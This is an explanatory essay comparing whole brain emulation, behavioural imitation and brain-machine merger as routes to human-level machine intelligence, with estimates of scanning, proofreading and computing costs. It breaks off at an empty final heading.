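# Two human-based routes to human-level machine intelligence: copying the mind and merging with machines

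## What full imitation and merger mean

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can. Researchers disagree about exactly how capable the machine must be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions that forecasters use. One requires systems that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical worker. A stricter one requires systems that equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all mental tasks, including learning new skills. Another compares the machine with a well-educated adult across ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory. All of these definitions concern what the machine can do and leave open how it works inside and where its abilities came from.

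Human-level machine intelligence might be reached in very different ways. The familiar one is engineered AI, in which people design and train software without trying to reproduce a particular brain. Today's leading AI systems are built this way. Two other routes start from human beings. Full imitation copies human cognition into a machine. Merger joins a living human brain to machines so closely that the two work as one thinking system.

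Merger fits the definition a little awkwardly. A person already does human-level work, so any system that includes a person meets the definition, even a mathematician with a pencil. For merger to count as a route to machine intelligence, the machine has to do a substantial share of the thinking.

### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a nerve cell that gathers signals from other neurons through branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input is strong enough, it sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, along another fibre called the axon. The axon leads to synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and of the order of 100 trillion synapses, or more than a thousand per neuron. A connectome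 is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that connect them. The map goes out of date because brains have plasticity, which means that their synapses and neurons change as they learn and remember.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that each of these things has a counterpart in a computer model of a brain. Modellers use the connectome to decide which artificial neurons to link. They use recordings from a living brain to find what the wiring doesn't show, such as how often the neurons fire and when. In the simplest spiking models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models track the ion channels, the tiny gates in the cell's membrane that produce the spike. The strength of each synapse can be a fixed number, or it can rise and fall according to past spikes. A model with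 fixed synapses might react much as the original brain did on the day of the scan, but it could not keep learning as that brain would have.

### Copying the brain and copying the behaviour

Full imitation can mean copying a person's brain or copying their behaviour. Copying the brain is called whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way. In behavioural imitation, developers instead train a model on records of what people say, choose or do, so that it responds as they would.

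Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal process that causes them. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces the internal causes and effects, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may capture the diarist's style and opinions very well, but it will probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

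The example somewhat favors emulation, because a diary records little of a life and the emulation is assumed to work perfectly. Much richer records would narrow the gap, but they might not close it.

Sandberg and Bostrom also express the distinction mathematically. Suppose the brain has a state x(t), and a rule f gives its next state from the current one and the input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second function g turns the state into an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, update rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A huge lookup table of somebody's answers could therefore be an excellent simulation without being an emulation.

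Even the definition of simulation is too demanding if taken strictly, because as few as three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy may then do something the original didn't do, but could plausibly have done.

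Researchers disagree a lot about what "a chosen level of biological detail" should mean. Zanichelli and colleagues try to set a minimum by grading models on seven dimensions: the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail inside each neuron, the resolution in time, and neuromodulation (chemical signalling that alters how neurons respond). At the bottom of these scales, the wiring is random or artificial, every neuron is of the same type, and nothing changes with experience. At the top, the model has a complete connectome with verified synapses, diverse cells, and connections that grow and disappear. To count as "whole brain" under their scheme, a model must include at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the minimum is a candidate for emulation, but its faithfulness is measured separately.

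Emulations also differ in how much of a particular person they preserve. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and learning ability without being anyone in particular, from an individual emulation, which keeps most of one brain's memories and skills. They also mention, but do not examine, an emulation that is a continuation of the original person. Human-level machine intelligence needs only the species-generic kind, so the project could succeed without allowing anyone to live on in a computer. Whether an emulation continues the original person matters greatly to the person scanned, because mapping a brain down to its synapses currently requires preserving it after death and cutting it into extremely thin slices.

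Behavioural imitation has no sharp boundary with engineered AI. A large language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which is a way of imitating people in general. Developers then train it to do tasks well, and resembling a human is no longer the main aim. In strict behavioural imitation, the model succeeds when it responds as the person being imitated would, mistakes included.

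### Three degrees of merger

The loosest form of merger is a device that a person controls. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. It can let someone move an artificial limb or a cursor. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise have to rely on menus. He thought such links were feasible because people learn so flexibly that the electrodes might not have to reach precisely chosen neurons. This is augmentation, which raises a person's abilities but leaves them in charge and doing all the thinking.

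In a closer degree of merger, the device takes part in the thinking. An implant could store memories or propose the next step in an argument, with results that arrive in the mind much as a person's own ideas do. One way to tell such a device from one the person only controls is to switch it off. Someone who loses a controlled device still knows what they want to do but cannot do it, while someone who loses a participating device may be unable to finish the thought. The test does not separate the two cleanly, because many engineers also need ordinary software to finish a thought. Vinge accepted a loose boundary and counted a person with a PhD and a good workstation as an early case of amplified intelligence.

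He was more cautious about the engineering. In 1993 he estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only with detailed knowledge of the visual system's fine structure and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel in addition to the brain's existing pathways would be far harder. He was sure that just putting a grid of receivers into a brain would not work, and proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the grid.

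Gradual replacement goes furthest, swapping parts of a living brain for artificial ones, one at a time, until little or none of the original is left. The best-known description is by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the version in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to model that layer. The patient can press a button that briefly hands the layer's work to the program, and should notice no difference. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

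The end result is the same as in whole brain emulation, but there is no single moment when the brain stops and a copy starts. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that anyone will achieve it this way first. The equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain and connect to it seamlessly, at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre, while the brain kept working. Anyone with such equipment could more easily use it to take a brain apart and scan the pieces.

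They also consider a person who relies more and more on outside software, until the biological brain is no longer essential. They do not count this as emulation, and they find its feasibility hard even to define. Still, the case suggests that a participating device could leave a machine doing the thinking, much as gradual replacement would, without anyone copying the brain.

Drugs and genetic changes might make people cleverer, perhaps much cleverer, but the thinking would still happen in living brains, so the result would not be machine intelligence. Turing (1950) met this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* when deciding what counted as a machine. He thought it was probably possible to rear a complete person from a single skin cell. He wrote that this would be a superb feat of biology, but that people would not be inclined to call it building a thinking machine, and he restricted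 his question to digital computers. Moravec made the more practical objection that genetically improved people would still think with neurons, which switch less than a thousand times per second, while computer parts of the 1980s already switched billions of times per second.

Vinge included biology among his routes, but he was asking how superhuman intelligence of any sort might arise. In his later *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he listed amplification through computer interfaces separately from amplification through bioscience. Cleverer people might build engineered AI sooner, but it would still have come by the engineered route.

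### Where the ideas came from

The idea of gradual replacement predates the digital computer. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), in which J. D. Bernal predicted that people would replace their brain cells with synthetic parts without any break in consciousness.

Turing introduced imitation of behaviour into the discussion. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to tell which is which. He granted that a machine might do badly because it thought very differently from a person, but argued that a machine that did well would settle the matter anyway. To build such a machine, he recommended writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, which is closer to training engineered AI than to copying an adult.

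In the same paper, Turing describes a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. He was answering a different objection, but his example illustrates the same difficulty as the diary, which is that outputs alone may not reveal the process behind them. People are more regular than Turing's program, which makes them easier to imitate.

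Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), the book from which *After Life* comes, brought mind transfer to a wide audience. Moravec expected engineered robots to match and then surpass human intelligence, and he proposed mind transfer as a way for people to keep up. The operation needs a robot surgeon with a "comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", and a world with such surgeons may well have human-level machines already.

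Vinge, by contrast, thought that improving human thinking through computers and networks was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He called this approach "intelligence amplification". He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Sandberg and Bostrom made whole brain emulation a research agenda with a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The roadmap divided the problem into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed emulation as one of five paths to intelligence beyond the human level. The others were artificial intelligence, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations, with no separate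 entry for behavioural imitation.

| Route | What it copies or joins | What results | Is the original person still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered AI | No particular brain | Software that does human-level work | There is no original person |
| Whole brain emulation | The brain's internal causes and effects | A computer model that behaves like the brain | Disputed; synapse-level scanning currently requires a dead brain |
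| Behavioural imitation | Records of what people say, choose or do | A model that responds as they would | Yes, separately from the model |
| Merger: controlled device | A living brain and a tool | A more capable person | Yes |
| Merger: participating device | A living brain and a machine that shares the thinking | One thinking system, part human and part machine | Yes at first; disputed as the machine's share grows |
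| Merger: gradual replacement | A living brain and the artificial parts that take over from it | A mostly or wholly artificial brain | Disputed |
| Drugs and genetics | Nothing | A cleverer person and no machine intelligence | Yes |

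## The case for emulating a human brain

The case for whole brain emulation starts from the fact that brains already produce human-level intelligence. Brains are physical systems, and computers can model physical systems, so a sufficiently accurate model of a brain should be able to do the brain's intellectual work. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued roughly that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be an artificial intelligence.

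Supporters like this route largely because nobody has to understand intelligence to follow it. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, compares emulation to moving an old program to a new kind of computer. A programmer could work out what the program does and rewrite it, or could write an emulator, which makes the new computer carry out the old one's basic operations, and then run the program unchanged. Writing an emulator requires knowing the old computer well but almost nothing about the program. For a brain, the basic operations are what neurons and synapses do, and the program is whatever genes and experience have encoded in their connections.

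Sandberg and Bostrom set out what has to be true for brain emulation to work. Brain activity has to be computable, or any part of it that is not computable must have no effect on behaviour. There has to be a level of detail, somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, at which modellers can safely ignore everything smaller. Scientists have to understand the components at that level well enough to model them, and someone has to be able to build a computer that can run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom also assume that modelling the brain and some parts of the body is enough.

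In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could achieve brain emulation by extending existing technologies, but they did not think this was true of AI. Engineered AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. Still, emulation has a recognisable series of steps, and people are working on each of them.

### Is thought computable?

The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the assumption that a computer could reproduce thought. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that mathematicians can do something no computer program can, so the brain must rely on physics that computers cannot reproduce.

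Penrose starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules rich enough to do arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose then supposes that some program F captures everything that human mathematicians can establish. If the mathematicians know that F never proves anything false, they can see that F's Gödel statement is true, even though F cannot prove it. This contradicts the supposition that F captures everything they can establish.

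The weak point is the claim that the mathematicians know F to be reliable. Their brains could be running a program that they can't know to be reliable. A program copied from a brain would include millions of gigabytes of data about synapses, and nobody could read through it and certify that it never makes a mistake. It probably would make mistakes, since mathematicians do. Turing gave a related reply in 1950. He accepted that a person might outdo one particular machine in this way, but pointed out that this doesn't amount to outdoing all machines, and that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of similar limits. Chalmers went further in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), arguing that assuming we know ourselves to be reliable leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are computers.

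Penrose also needs new physics, because a computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics to any desired accuracy, although often very slowly. He proposed that gravity makes quantum states collapse in a non-computable way. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that this happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds in the warm, wet brain. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and raised the estimate to as much as about 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still shorter than a single spike.

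There is little evidence for Penrose's claim that neurons do something non-computable. If he were right, the objection would be serious, because a model of neurons and synapses would leave out something essential that more computing power could not supply. But neurons would still be physical objects, so engineers might be able to build a device that used the same physics.

### Preserving the brain

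An emulation project would begin by preserving a brain. Brain tissue starts to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply, but a scan could take years. Laboratories that map animal brains therefore pump a fixative, such as glutaraldehyde, through the blood vessels as the animal dies. The fixative bonds neighbouring proteins together, which keeps the cells' structure intact.

Fixed tissue still deteriorates slowly, and ordinary freezing fills it with damaging ice crystals. McIntyre and Fahy (2015), in *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, describe a method that avoids both problems. After the fixative, they gradually pump in ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of car antifreeze, until it reaches about 65%. They then cool the brain to about −135 °C, where it turns into a glass without forming ice. When they rewarmed rabbit and pig brains and examined samples under an electron microscope,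 the synapses and fibres looked well preserved. In principle, a person's brain could be stored this way for decades after death, until someone was able to scan it.

The images are good evidence that the wiring survives, but weaker evidence that the many kinds of molecule that affect how a synapse works do too. The fixative is lethal and nobody knows how to reverse its effects, so the method preserves information for a future scanner but would not allow revival. It works best if the fixative goes in before the heart stops or immediately afterwards, which is not possible in most deaths.

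### Slicing, expanding and imaging

Synapses are a few hundred nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers generally want voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, of 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details less than about 250 nanometres apart.

The established solution is electron microscopy. A machine cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, or shaves the surface off a block layer by layer, and a microscope images each layer with a beam of electrons. The fastest microscopes split the beam into 91 that work in parallel. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such a microscope to average up to 200 million voxels per second over years of continuous use, including downtime and sample changes.

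A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels 10 nanometres across. One microscope would need about 80 years to image it, so 20 microscopes would need about four. A human brain, at about 1,200 cubic centimetres, is 2,400 times larger. Imaging it would take about 190,000 microscope-years, so finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes running at once. Each one costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. If a microscope lasts five years, the total would be roughly $40 billion to $760 billion.

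Expansion microscopy enlarges the brain instead. Technicians soak thin sections of tissue in chemicals that form a gel, like the absorbent material in nappies, and anchor the tissue's molecules to it. When they add water, the gel swells evenly and carries the molecules with it. A light microscope can then distinguish details that were too close together before. A 16-fold expansion in each direction would turn a human brain into about five cubic metres of gel.

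Existing expansion methods are slow. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one called LICONN, which reaches a resolution of about 20 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third. Its developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running all year would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, nearly five times as long as with electron microscopy.

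However, LICONN's developers used a standard light microscope without optimising it for speed. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records voxels about 56 times faster and costs only $175,000 to $250,000. If someone could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years, and enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. Nobody has built this combination, and ExA-SPIM as demonstrated resolves details of about 250 nanometres in the original tissue, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. The estimate also leaves out labour and chemicals, and it assumes a single round of imaging, although labelling many different proteins takes repeated rounds.

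| Method | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy, at LICONN's speed | 370 microscope-years | 900,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy, with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM's (hypothetical) | 7 microscope-years | 16,000 microscope-years |

At two bytes per voxel, images of a whole human brain would take up about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes). For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025. One existing compression method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. This would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes (19 million terabytes), which large technology companies can probably store already.

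### Tracing the neurons

Software has to work out which voxels in the images belong to which neuron, following every fibre from one layer to the next. At 20 nanometres per layer, an axon only one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can split the axon in two or join it to a different neuron. People then have to find and correct the mistakes.

Until recently, this was the most expensive part of the process. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. When the team released the data, it had corrected 104 of about 16,000 cells. At 3.5 hours each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people.

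AI has greatly reduced the work. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that Google Research released in 2025, first generates many possible ways to join fragments into neurons. A second model, which uses a larger region of the image, then identifies which of the resulting shapes look like real neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold increase in how much tissue can be proofread in a given time, on high-quality electron microscope images.

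Protein barcodes could also make tracing easier. Researchers inject viruses carrying genes for a set of distinctive proteins. Each neuron picks up a random subset of the genes and makes the corresponding proteins, so the same combination, its barcode, appears throughout its fibres. After the animal dies, the researchers stain for each protein in turn to read the barcodes. If a slice is missing or a fibre becomes too faint to follow, the software can look for the same barcode on the other side of the gap. The research organisation E11 Bio used 18 proteins in a small piece of mouse hippocampus and made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than with a single colour.

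A set of 18 proteins allows 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, combinations, so in a large brain many neurons would share a barcode. Two neurons with the same barcode only cause confusion if their fibres come close together. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, only about 10 million neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. The tracer could often separate even those by their positions.

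Getting the barcodes into the neurons is a bigger problem. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that travels through the bloodstream and reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. The cells also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need a brain-wide gene treatment before death. Barcodes would be no use for an already preserved brain.

### The price of a mouse brain

The effect of these advances is clearest for the mouse, because there are estimates from before and after them. Maximilian Schons, who co-led the 2025 report on brain emulation, describes both in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks it could be done for $100 million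 in about five years with expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER.

The claim about proofreading is plausible. Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, which Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work, proofreading would cost about $74 million. Without the 84-fold improvement, it would cost about $6.3 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range. So this one advance could account for most of the fall in cost.

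The total is uncertain, though. Google tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images, while the barcodes and the cheaper imaging use light microscopes, so a single project may not get all the savings. E11 Bio's demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one part in 50,000 of a mouse brain. Spending $74 million on proofreading would also leave only $26 million for everything else.

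Schons's own team has also published higher figures. Their short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more, but a chart in the same document budgets $1 billion for one. The summary puts the cost of a working mouse emulation at $1 billion or more, and a human one at $10 billion or more.

The figure for a human brain looks low unless costs keep falling quickly. At PATHFINDER's rate and $10 an hour, proofreading a human brain would cost about $180 billion, so tracing would have to become almost entirely automatic. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,000 for the first worm connectome in 1986, and the team projects that the cost will approach $1 by 2030. Even at $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion. AI tools have improved fast enough that a further hundredfold reduction is quite possible, and slicing,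 staining and imaging would then become the main expense.

### From a wiring diagram to a working model

A connectome leaves out how strongly neurons affect one another, so modellers would ideally record the activity of every neuron in the living brain before scanning it. That won't be possible in people for the foreseeable future. Even the best optical methods can only distinguish individual cells to a depth of a little over a millimetre, and they rely on genetic changes that researchers make in animals but not in people.

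Modellers will therefore have to infer how each part behaves from how it looks and what it contains, and some evidence suggests they can. Zanichelli and colleagues cite experiments in mouse cortex that combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy and showed that larger synapses are reliably stronger. Expansion microscopy can add chemical information. LICONN's developers labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. Other researchers have labelled more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain.

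Zanichelli and colleagues propose training a model on small animals, where researchers can record the living brain and then map it. The model would learn to predict a neuron's electrical behaviour from its structure and chemistry. Researchers would then apply it to human tissue that had never been recorded. Nobody yet knows how well rules learned from fish and flies would carry over to people, or how much detail the model would need.

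A mistake would also be most serious here. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had failed to label an important protein could not go back and label it. A sensible project would emulate many mouse brains, and probably monkey brains, before it scanned a human one.

### Running the model

The cost of running an emulation depends on how the modeller represents a neuron. The simplest common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single voltage u that obeys

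τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R·I

Here, I is the incoming current, u₀ is the resting voltage, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When u passes a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. Simulating the neuron this way takes about 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond.

A more realistic model divides the neuron into compartments, such as the cell body and several stretches of dendrite, and tracks the ion channels in each. Zanichelli and colleagues use a version with five compartments as their moderately complex case. They combine it with synapses that weaken or strengthen for a short time after use. Each neuron takes about 3.5 million operations per second. Each synapse takes only about eight operations per step, but with 10,000 steps per second that comes to 80,000. The totals for a human brain are:

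- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Synapses account for 98% of the computation, and the overall total is also about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The web version of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives a rounded figure of 10¹⁹ and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

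Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI, can do about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain models need, so the arithmetic alone would take about 210,000 chips. But the chips also have to read data from memory. If each synapse needs 16 bytes and the program reads every synapse 10,000 times per second, the chips have to move 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. An H100 can read about three trillion bytes per second from its memory, so this would take about nine million chips, most of them doing very little arithmetic.

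Nearly all of that reading is unnecessary. A typical neuron fires only a few times per second, and the state of a synapse changes predictably between spikes. The program can therefore wait until a spike arrives and then calculate all the changes to the synapse since the previous spike in one step. This cuts the arithmetic for synapses by a factor of several hundred and the data traffic by even more.

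| What the chips have to do | H100s if every synapse updates at every step | H100s if synapses update only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 210,000 | About 5,000 |
| Moving synapse data | 9 million | 4,000 in theory, perhaps 12,000 to 36,000 in practice |
| Holding synapse data | 34,000 | 34,000 |

(The last column assumes one spike per second on average. In practice, chips read scattered data much less efficiently than data stored in order.)

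The program must still keep every synapse in memory, even the inactive ones. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 2.7 petabytes fills about 34,000 of them. Adding the data needed for long-term learning, and storing many of the numbers less precisely to save space, brings the total to about 3.5 petabytes, or a little over 40,000 chips. If modellers could discard the weakest 70% or so of synapses without changing how the brain behaves, roughly 10,000 chips would be enough, but nobody has shown that they could. A reasonable estimate for emulating one person in real time is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

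Hardware on this scale already exists. Zanichelli and colleagues mention xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which by this estimate could emulate between two and ten people. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, which would reduce the requirement to between 3,500 and 12,000 chips. However, memory has improved much more slowly than processing power. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan, a leading supercomputer of 2024, has about 42,000 times the processing power of a leading one from 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

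Simplifying the neurons alone hardly reduces the number of chips needed. Replacing five-compartment neurons with integrate-and-fire ones cuts the arithmetic for neurons at least 80-fold. If every synapse updates at every step, the total arithmetic hardly falls, because neurons accounted for only 2% of it. If synapses update only when a spike arrives, the total falls about 16-fold, but the synapses take up as much memory as before, so the number of chips barely changes. Using substantially fewer chips requires simplifying the synapses as well, for example by giving each one a fixed strength. That reduces the memory to about one petabyte but leaves out ways in which real synapses change.

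The computing power required, however, rises quickly with more detail. With 500 compartments per neuron, the arithmetic for neurons alone would take about 450,000 H100s. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second for a very coarse model of the brain's networks and 10³⁰ for one that tracks how clusters of molecules are distributed inside each cell. Running the second model would take hundreds of billions of machines like El Capitan, and following every molecule individually would take far more. So the case for emulation depends heavily on the assumption that modellers can ignore most of what molecules do.

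In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China made the largest attempt so far, simulating 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, even though it had only 47.8 trillion synapses. As Asimov Press explains, the researchers had no human connectome and estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of them. The simulation therefore tested computing hardware but provides little evidence about whether an emulation would think.

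### Giving it a body

A brain without a body would receive no sights or sounds and could not act. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that people deteriorate mentally when deprived of sensation, so an emulation would need at least a simulated body in a simulated world. The program would turn images and sounds into spikes in the sensory nerves, and spikes in the motor nerves into movement or speech.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how closely this body has to match the original. People tune their reflexes and skills to the length and weight of their own limbs, and hormones from the rest of the body constantly affect mood and motivation. Someone in a generic body might be clumsy and not feel like themselves. On the other hand, people who lose limbs or get cochlear implants remain recognisably the same, and brains adapt to new bodies if they can learn.

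The second view seems more relevant to human-level machine intelligence. The emulation would have to see, hear, read and communicate, but it could do most intellectual work even if it walked clumsily. It would still need a reasonable imitation of the body's chemistry, since a brain with the wrong hormones might be unable to work. Physics software from robotics can already simulate muscles and joints in detail, so the body's mechanics are probably among the easier parts of the project.

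### What a working emulation would make possible

An emulation is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, so its operators could copy it. Training a human expert takes decades, and each new expert has to start from the beginning. Once an emulation had learned a skill, its operators could make a thousand copies that already had it. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to consist mostly of copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. He imagines an emulated worker copying themselves in the morning to do a single task, and the copy ending or retiring when it finishes.

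Operators could also save an emulation and pause it. To the emulated person, a pause of ten years would feel like no time. Sandberg and Bostrom mention backup copies, from which someone could resume after an accident, and the possibility of "digital immortality", although that depends on whether a copy is the same person. Researchers could run the same mind twice from the same moment, changing one thing, which psychologists can't do with living people.

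The supply of chips would limit how many copies could run at once. At $20,000 an hour or more, an emulated engineer would cost far more than a living one, so the economic benefits that Hanson describes would require much cheaper hardware or much more efficient models.

Speeding emulations up would be harder still. Hanson's typical emulation thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. With 20,000 H100s, each chip would handle about 4.3 million neurons and take 11 to 22 millionths of a second to do the arithmetic for one step. Each step covers 100 millionths of a second of brain activity, so the emulation could run at most four to nine times faster than a person, and moving data between chips would slow it further. At a thousand times human speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a millionth of a second. Light travels only 30 metres in that time. Chips that model distant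 parts of the brain could exchange signals less often, because real spikes also take time to travel. Even so, a thousandfold speed-up would probably require a compact machine designed specifically for emulation.

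## The case for imitating human behaviour instead of the brain

Behavioural imitation needs only records of what people say and do, so it avoids most of the costs of emulation.

Some argue that imitation could copy intelligence because, with enough varied records, the most efficient way to predict what people write is to reproduce the thinking behind it. Suppose a text contains "47 × 86 =". To predict what a careful writer puts next, a model needs the answer, 4,042. It could memorise this answer, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model with limited storage will get far more of them right if it learns to multiply. The same applies to the last line of a proof or the diagnosis at the end of a doctor's notes. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) claims more cautiously that models trained on huge amounts of human text can mimic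 people's style, knowledge and cognitive processes, to varying degrees.

The weakness in this argument is that a model may learn a shortcut instead of the thinking behind people's behaviour, since a shortcut sometimes predicts the behaviour nearly as well. Text also leaves out much of the thinking. A published proof rarely mentions the weeks of failed attempts before it, so a model that learns from finished proofs has to infer how people find them.

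### Next-word training and training by reward

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, based on the words so far, as *Language models and psychological sciences* explains. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its penalty is −log p, and training adjusts the model to make the average penalty as small as possible. On text that people wrote, the average splits into two parts:

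average penalty = H(people) + D(people ‖ model)

H measures how unpredictable people's words are even to an ideal predictor, and training cannot reduce it. D measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies with which people choose each word, and it reaches zero only when the two match exactly. Next-word training therefore literally trains the model to imitate people, including their mistakes. If one writer in ten gets 47 × 86 wrong, the ideal model gives wrong answers a total probability of 10%.

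Developers then usually train the model by reward. They score its answers, using human ratings or automatic checks such as whether a program runs, and make high-scoring answers more likely. A common method also penalises the model for drifting away from its earlier, imitative self. The best compromise gives each answer y the probability

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the old model holds the new one back. Suppose the imitative model gives an excellent solution only 1% of the time, and that this solution scores 5 points more than the alternatives. With β = 1, its probability rises to about 60%. The new model would routinely do what people rarely do.

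Imitation ends at this step, because the reward depends on whether the answer is good, not on whether a person would have given it. But reward training still depends on imitation, because if the old model would never produce an answer, p_old in the formula is zero and no reward can make that answer more likely. In practice developers repeat the process many times, so the model's answers can become very different from anything people wrote. The abilities of the leading AI systems therefore show what imitation followed by reward can do, and are weaker evidence of what imitation can do alone.

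### Passing for a person

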